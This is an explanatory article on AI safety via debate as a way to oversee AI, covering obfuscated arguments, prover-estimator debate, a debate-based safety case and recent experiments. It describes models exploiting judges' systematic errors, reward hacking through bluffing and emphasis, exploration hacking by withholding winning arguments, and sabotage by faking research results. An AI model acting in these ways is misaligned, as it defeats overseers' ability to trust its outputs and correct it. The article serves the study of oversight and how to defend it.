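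"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins, and the judge doesn't have to compare every destination in the world. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because she would be admitting that Alaska was not the best choice. Similarly, an amateur Go player who can't judge a professional's moves can still see who won the game.

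The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this is true, but they support it with a theorem about an idealised judge, a computer program that can make only quick checks.

Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If one model offers a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. If two models play perfectly against each other over many rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed longer than the age of the universe.

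Suppose Alice says there are 82,026 prime numbers up to 1,048,576, when there are actually 82,025. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test that number.

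The same debate about all numbers of up to 100 digits would take about 330 rounds. But no existing computer could count the primes among them, so Bob would not know which half to challenge. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both models have unlimited computing power and never miss a winning reply. Irving and colleagues therefore offer the theorem only as an analogy.

Real models will fail to find some replies, and training may cycle between honesty and lying. Both models could become honest and then lose the ability to refute lies because they no longer encounter any, so the first model to start lying again would win.

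Questions that involve chance are also difficult. If Alice simulates a year's weather, she can choose the outcomes so that each day looks plausible but the year as a whole is extremely unlikely. Bob then can't point to any single faulty step.

Some questions are too hard to settle in the time available. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a model that admits this and shows why. The judge has to be strict about accepting this answer, or the models will give it to every question.

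### An error that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious problem, which had appeared in debates between people. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate obfuscation with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Somebody can make a 600-digit number by multiplying two secret primes of similar size. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but ordinary computers have no known efficient way to find the factors.

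Alice nevertheless claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he has to guess. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to catch her.

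The honest computer in refereed delegation could compare each state with its own record, but Bob has no record of the factors. In this example he could ask the judge to run the quick test instead. On harder questions he may only have good reason to suspect a mistake somewhere. The judge can't just take his word for it, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

One solution, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Under these rules, an honest debater with realistic computing power can always win. Alice could not make her argument about the 600-digit number, because it would be far too long to write. But an honest Alice who has written a large program would also have to document how and why every part of it works,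 including the parts that nobody doubts.

### A critic who gives probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Debates stay short because Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true and no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
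2. Alice bets that his probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet. She also divides the claim into smaller claims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with higher stakes. At the end, a person judges the last claim, which settles the last and largest bet.

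Suppose Bob gives the main claim a probability of 40 per cent and Alice bets that this is too low. If his probabilities for the smaller claims imply 70 per cent, she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. Bob can prevent this by keeping his probabilities consistent. But if he keeps doubting a true claim through all the smaller claims, the person who judges at the end will contradict him when the stakes are highest.

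Bob can now say that each of Alice's claims about the ten ranges is 90 per cent likely to be true but that they are certainly not all true, so he can reject her conclusion without knowing where the factor is. If she picks a range and bets that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero.

The same tactic can defeat a correct argument. If a conclusion depends on 100 claims, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each claim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by proving any one of them.

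The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the probability that the conclusion is wrong must be at most *ρε*, for some small number *ρ*. In the argument with 100 claims, *ρ* is 100.

The question of whether most studies of a drug found it effective is much more stable. Suppose 40 out of 60 did. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so Bob can reject the conclusion only by giving the 40 an average probability of at least 25 per cent of being wrong. Here *ρ* is 4. If the studies are sound, Alice can choose one that Bob doubts and show that his estimate was far too high.

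Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice comes out ahead on average, however much computing power Bob has, if she knows the answers to the smaller claims and can find one stable way to divide the argument. If she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from coming out ahead, whether or not her argument is stable, and it needs only moderately more computing power than hers. The protocol may therefore reject some correct arguments, but a well-trained Bob should catch obfuscated false ones.

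These guarantees become less practical as arguments grow. In the proof, Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guaranteed reward for an honest Alice also shrinks as the debate gets deeper. If *ρ* is 4 and she divides the argument five times, the reward is 1/4,096 of the largest stake, which noise in training could easily obscure.

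The first version of the main theorem also used a wrong definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision. The theorem does not show that models will learn the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained very small language models under these rules, and the models did not learn it.

### How much the judge has to decide

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge must read, measured in bits, each of which can answer one yes-or-no question. In their simplest design, Alice writes out the result of every elementary step in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are *s* steps, the judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which step Bob means. The judge then reads the result of that step and the two values that went into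 it, a total of

log₂ *s* + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

They also prove that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They give a figure of around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, which is about right if the work of checking grows in proportion to the question's length. If it grows with the square of the length, the formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few.

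The calculation again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it ignores the length of what they write. It also counts bits, but a human judgement can be much harder than reading a bit. An expert may need a day to decide whether a study is badly designed, and may still get it wrong.

If a whole debate comes down to one judgement, a mistake in that judgement decides the result. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many training debates, but a dishonest debater can seek out systematic ones. Suppose a judge always gets a particular 1 per cent of questions wrong, and these are scattered at random. If Alice can steer the debate towards any of 200 final questions, there is an 87 per cent chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong. Winning through a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right is called judge exploitation.

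According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata warned in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggested that a diverse jury might help, but that one whose members share a bias would not.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, discusses how to make debate less vulnerable to such errors. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. A dishonest debater could use such blocks to keep the judge from considering a question that would expose a lie, so the designer would have to limit this right.

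### Courts and machines compared

In Philadelphia, a murder defendant's place in a queue affected how good a lawyer he got. A debate can largely avoid unequal skill between the two sides because Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model with the same computing power. The speaking order may still favour one of them, but the organiser can measure this advantage and run each debate a second time with the order reversed. In prover-estimator debate, the two models have different jobs, so equal ability does not guarantee an equal contest.

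The organiser of an AI debate can replay it from any point, whereas a court usually tries a case once. If a claim wins only 52 out of 100 replays, the verdict in any one replay depends a lot on chance. The organiser can also ask for the judge's opinion after every statement. If that opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate is probably not working.

Lawyers have to argue for the side they represent, but in Irving and colleagues' design each model chooses which answer to defend, so neither has to lie. Both may still choose the same false answer, and then the judge hears no dispute, as happens to the client whose two computers return the same wrong result.

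This is more likely with machines because two copies of a model will often overlook the same error, and replaying the debate will not reveal it. Adding copies of the judge hardly helps either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model judged 46.3 per cent of the items in one test correctly, and a jury of five copies judged 48.2 per cent correctly.

An organiser can inspect the contestants' internal calculations, which no court can do with a lawyer. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each model access to the other's calculations, which they expect would make deliberate lies easy to detect, though not necessarily easy to refute. Both kinds of contest still need some evidence that the judge can trust. A model can quote from a long document if the judge can check the quotation, but arguing about how a coin landed is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

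A model may face the same judge thousands of times in training, whereas a lawyer may appear before the same judge a few dozen times in a career. Training reinforces whatever wins, including phrases that fool the judge as well as sound arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that, with current models and rules, debate training will produce models that exploit the judge unless the designer restricts them. In its tests, limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

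Test cases mixed into the training can reveal when a debater is exploiting the judge. If one debater wins more and more often while the judge's verdicts on those cases get worse, that debater has probably found a weakness in the judge.

### What a company would have to show

Buhl and colleagues asked what a company would need to prove before relying on debate. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. In their scenario, a company has a model that is slightly better than people at AI research. The model works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main danger they examine is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

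Their argument rests on four claims.

| Claim | Proposed support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the model to debate almost as well as possible | A proof that good play needs only realistic computing power, and signs that more training brings little improvement | The model may avoid trying some winning arguments, so training never reinforces them |
| A model that debates this well gives correct answers nearly all the time | A proof that a short debate gives nearly the same result as exploring every possible argument, and trial debates to test the judges | Obfuscated or unstable arguments, and systematic mistakes by human judges |
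| The model makes no more mistakes in use than the company has allowed for | Further training by debate on the work it is actually doing | The company must be able to tolerate mistakes made before each update |
| The remaining mistakes cannot cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and resets between tasks | Mistakes that look harmless separately may work together, even across different runs |

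Buhl and colleagues call the gap in the first row exploration hacking. Suppose Alice could win with a certain argument but never uses it because she would rather people didn't learn about it. Training then cannot reward that argument, and her results level off as if she had reached her best. One proposed test is to train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If her rewards hardly fall, she was probably already playing close to her best. Nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

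The last claim depends partly on how many mistakes the model makes and how many it would need for sabotage. A model that takes 10,000 actions in one run and gets 0.1 per cent of them wrong makes ten mistakes on average. Buhl and colleagues assume that it chooses those mistakes to do as much damage as possible. If sabotage would take 50 bad actions, the company has a comfortable margin. If it would take only five, the model could succeed even though 99.9 per cent of its actions are correct.

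Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with the techniques available in 2025. Their sketch also covers only uses where a few mistakes are tolerable. If a single wrong action could cause a disaster, retraining the model afterwards would be too late.

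## What experiments with debating AI models have found

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The researchers know the right answer and the judge does not, so they can count how often the judge chooses it in each format.

Before 2025, debate helped most reliably when the debaters could see facts the judge could not. In experiments by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters had read a long story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right more often after a debate than after a consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the mistakes in Michael's human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024 a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tried tasks without hidden text,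 and judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. Consultancy may also have looked worse than it was because, according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one early study believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better-calibrated judge, again with a hidden story, and found that judges still became more accurate as the debaters became more skilful.

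### People who start with the wrong answer

Researchers later studied whether debate can change the minds of people who already have an opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged several factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

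The consultant defended a true or a false answer at random. Judges were right about 84 per cent of the time when it defended the true answer and 37 per cent when it defended the false one. At those rates, a consultant that was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would have helped judges more than debate did. Debate therefore makes most sense when nobody can be confident that the model is right that often, as with the hardest questions.

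Carro and colleagues tested people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew much about. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, and each participant judged only one session.

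Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate. After a consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which could be due to chance. Going by the percentages, about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups that small, chance could also explain the nine-point difference in their final accuracy, and 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than a coin toss. But the improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, and it was in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues' result.

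People's confidence after a debate also helped indicate whether they were right. In a larger pool of Carro and colleagues' participants, those who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the pool. An organiser could accept confident verdicts and review the rest more closely.

### AI judges who start with the right answer

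Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows how often some of these judges were right when the researchers had not told them what to believe.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

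Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, the smallest of the six, were statistically significant.

The results differ from those with people partly because most of these judges had few mistakes to correct. Suppose a debate corrects half of a judge's mistakes but also overturns one in ten of its correct answers. A judge starting at 41 per cent accuracy would rise to about 66 per cent, but one starting at 90 per cent would fall to 86 per cent.

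The judges' starting accuracy cannot explain all of the results, though. In another version, Carro and colleagues told the AI judges what to believe about each topic. These beliefs were false half the time, so the judges' accuracy began near 50 per cent. Debate then raised it to 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 61 per cent for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for the other three large models. A model told to believe something may only be following an instruction, so this version is weak evidence of how it would treat a mistake of its own.

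### What the critic has to add

A company that uses debate to train a model needs to know whether the judge can mark the model's work correctly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model wrote a solution, a second copy commented on it, and a weaker model from the same developer, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct.

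*When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update by the same researchers, added mathematics problems. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100 in four conditions. Each score averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores badly.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
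|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
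| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Adding one critique to the solution raised the score by between 7 and 19 points in four of the eight rows and made little difference in the other four. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because they compare a full debate with the author's defence. In the fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, the defence had lowered the score, and the debate only restored it.

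Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairings where debate helped in the original experiments, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separated success from failure in those experiments. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In a sample of correct verdicts they reviewed, the larger Qwen judge had checked the solution for itself about 98 per cent of the time, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so 82 per cent of the time after a consultancy but only 31 per cent after a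 debate. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings cannot show which matters more.

The update casts doubt on how much checking even the better judges did. The larger Qwen judge's success rate, measured as recall, was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. Problems the critic gets wrong are likely to be harder, which exaggerates the difference, but Elasky and colleagues accept that their judges may mostly have been approving the critic's opinion. A judge who does that gives no protection against a dishonest critic. Anyone planning to use this format should first measure how accurate the critic's opinion is without a judge, then test whether the judge resists critics who are deliberately wrong.

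### Who chooses the sides

The critic in these experiments could agree with the solution. A commenter on the update objected that the format was not really adversarial and that "it just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a marker with an assistant. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was collaborative and said they wanted to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rules. The commenter also suspected that the scoring favoured debate, because it penalises judges who accept most answers. When the results were recalculated with a measure that corrects for this, debate still came out ahead of the author's defence in the same five pairings.

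The objection matters because a critic with nothing to gain from winning behaves more like a colleague than a defence lawyer. The experiments show that a good second opinion helps some judges, but not what happens when the critic benefits each time the judge rejects a solution.

Assigning sides creates a different problem. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions with an AI judge, models argue better for positions they already hold. If a model argues badly for answers it thinks are false, an assigned debate favours the truth, but that advantage may disappear once training makes the model better at winning. Assigning sides also makes consultancy look worse, since the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time.

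Letting both models choose their answers avoids this but leaves some questions without a debate. In *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning* (Ranaldi and Ranaldi, 2026), two expert models defended only answers they believed, so every debate began with a real disagreement. A weaker judge given these debates did consistently better than single experts on six kinds of task.

### Several judges instead of one

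People in Carro and colleagues' study did best when their votes were combined. Majority decisions were right 62.5 per cent of the time after a debate, up from 43.1 per cent. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These figures come from recombining judgments people made in other versions of the experiment, so a test with real panels would be useful.

Discussing the case in small groups did not add to these gains. These participants were right about 63 per cent of the time after the debate and 62 per cent after the discussion. This is consistent with Condorcet's theorem, which assumes that jurors make mistakes independently.

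AI panels gained much less. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate when they had to agree, falling from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority tended to give in. In panels of identical models, those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one (26 per cent compared with 18 per cent in panels of three). In panels of different models this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58 to 64 per cent. The researchers had again told each judge what to believe, so the exact rates may differ in ordinary use.

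Other studies of AI judges also find little benefit from using more of them. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge, which cost a third as much to run. When the judges debated with each other, no group did as well as its strongest member. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) likewise found that a majority vote of five judges did not beat the best one. Even a unanimous AI panel is weak evidence of what a person would decide. In a study described in the same paper, when all twelve AI judges preferred the same response, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6 per cent of the time.

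### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but of the experiments described so far, only one early study used debate wins to train the models.

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the clearest test so far in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge's verdicts as training rewards. In the test, the same model plays both Alice, who answers a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour Alice, she earns a reward of 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

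The researchers compared this with training Alice without Bob, and with training her on the correct answers. On problems she had not seen in training, her accuracy peaked at about 72.6 per cent without Bob, 74.7 per cent with him and 77.3 per cent when trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the other two methods, or about 45 per cent.

Two points is a small gain, but debate also kept accuracy from falling later. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising after her accuracy began to fall, because she was learning to influence the judge instead of solving the problems. The judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy levelled off near its peak. A company training a model on questions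 without known answers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so it needs a method that does not depend on stopping training at the right moment.

When the company puts the model to use, it keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob does not have to be honest. The team's account of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The comparison was partly accurate, since Bob learned to find real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and tried to impress the judge with emphasis.

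Rewards also mattered more than instructions. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, because he got no reward for it. In another test the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned in training to ignore this and solve the problems. This is consistent with Kant's claim that good laws could govern even a nation of devils, although overriding a written instruction is a much weaker test than overriding a goal that a model has learned for itself.

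Without the word limits mentioned in the last section, Bob won almost every debate in early trials and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. Bob has the advantage of seeing her solution before he writes, while she has to write one that will withstand any attack he chooses.

A further experiment showed that finding an error is easier than convincing the judge of it. Bob learned to classify solutions well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too erratic, for him to learn what worked.

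Wells and colleagues (2026) trained another model in a similar way, also on mathematics and with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions improved even though the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious attacks. This can happen because training favours correct answers as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepted only 20 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones, for example, it would be mistaken about most correct solutions, but they would still be twice as likely to earn a reward. That advantage would disappear if the critic were equally successful against correct and wrong solutions.

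Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of its problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning, which gave it room to improve. Both studies found that solutions can improve, but the judge stayed reliable in only one.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training large models is expensive, so Gould and colleagues (2026), at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tried a substitute called best-of-*N* selection. A model writes several solutions, and the researchers keep the one the judge rates highest. Like training, this favours whatever the judge rates highly, but it leaves the model unchanged.

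The experiment used 28 questions in programming, visual logic and formal mathematical proof. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. That made more than 52,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if Alice, Bob or both submitted their most successful attempts.

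Choosing the judge's favourite solution raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the logic puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. The drop disappeared when the judge read an ordinary critique first. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference overall. Letting the solver think for an equal amount of extra text helped less than debate on programming and logic, so the extra text alone does not explain the gains there. On formal proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate.

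An important limitation of the method is that every question starts afresh, so a debater cannot discover a trick on one question and use it on the next. Arcadia Alignment also used judges that gave a score without reasoning first, and turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. With only 28 questions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from stronger critics.

### When the debaters did not learn

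Early results have been much less encouraging for prover-estimator debate, in which one model gives probabilities and the other bets against them. Guan and Hou trained small Llama models to debate questions about long passages of text. Two larger models made the final judgment on whether the last claim in each debate was true.

The estimator, which should have learned to give accurate probabilities, remained right only about 60 per cent of the time. The prover hardly changed its behaviour during training and usually lost its bets. The first models had one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

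A sample debate suggests why. The smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to settle, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability near 50 per cent. Winning a bet against such an estimator depends more on luck than on argument.

Guan and Hou conclude that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence does not establish this, because their debaters never became competent enough to play the game as its designers intended. The experiment is good evidence that a protocol can be hard to learn even if it provably works for ideal players. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) expect, on theoretical grounds, a protocol to be easier to train if honesty is the best strategy against any opponent.

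### Why the studies disagree

The disagreements are clearest in the results on rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found that letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. Judges reached the same verdict with and without the replies in at least 94 per cent of cases where debate helped. Kenton and colleagues also saw no advantage from replies with their standard judge. But when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length, letting Alice reply helped the judge stay reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the standard judge and no reply. In the best-of-*N* experiment, replies helped with programming and logic but hurt with formal proofs.

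A reply is probably most valuable when the critic has a reason to exaggerate and the judge cannot detect the exaggeration. Elasky and colleagues' critic had no such reason, so a reply had little to correct. The critic facing Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge had learned to bluff, and the judge often believed it. Redirect examination mattered for the same reason in the earlier model of cross-examination, because it discouraged attacks that an answer could refute. The trained replies were not always good arguments, however, since Alice also learned to use emphasis and accusation.

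The studies also differ on whether the critic needs training. In the best-of-*N* experiment, an ordinary critic did about as well as a carefully selected one. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, however, training Alice against a critic that never changed worked no better than training her without one. These results can both be right, because choosing among 50 solutions exploits a fixed critic's weaknesses only to a limited extent, while a model in training can gradually learn what that critic overlooks, just as it learns what the judge overlooks. Success in a selection experiment therefore doesn't prove that a fixed critic will still work when a model is trained against it.

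Differences between tasks explain some of the remaining variation. When the judge cannot see the story, a debater can win by quoting the decisive passage, and the judge only has to read it. When everyone sees the same program, the debater must explain an error that the judge has already missed. In that case, debate depends on how much more able the critic is than the judge. The critic has little to add if the difference is too small, and the judge may have to take the critic's word if it is too large.

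### Questions without checkable answers

Nearly all the training experiments used problems with answers that a computer could check. Researchers need such problems to measure success, but a company with such problems can train directly on the correct answers, which worked better than debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. The company needs debate for work that a computer can't check, such as designing an experiment, summarising a long record, weighing competing values or carrying out a research project over several days. None of the training studies shows that debate improves this kind of work.

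Debates about research may be harder to judge than debates about calculations. A calculation is right or wrong regardless of how well someone defends it, but a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection to a research plan from one that only sounds expert. Readers of research also often need to trust the reasoning, whereas Kenton and colleagues scored only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as correct.

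The 2026 training and selection studies all used AI judges too. The people in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues judged models that had not been trained to persuade them through debate. No one knows how well people would judge debaters that had been through thousands of rounds of such training. Researchers have also yet to test trained debaters on long arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw, which Guan and Hou planned to study but did not get to.

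The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth on such tasks. This would reveal some failures, but the powerful model may miss the same errors as the judge. A researcher could also add a serious flaw to half of a set of sound experimental plans, train the debaters on other plans, and then see whether judges still catch the flaws.
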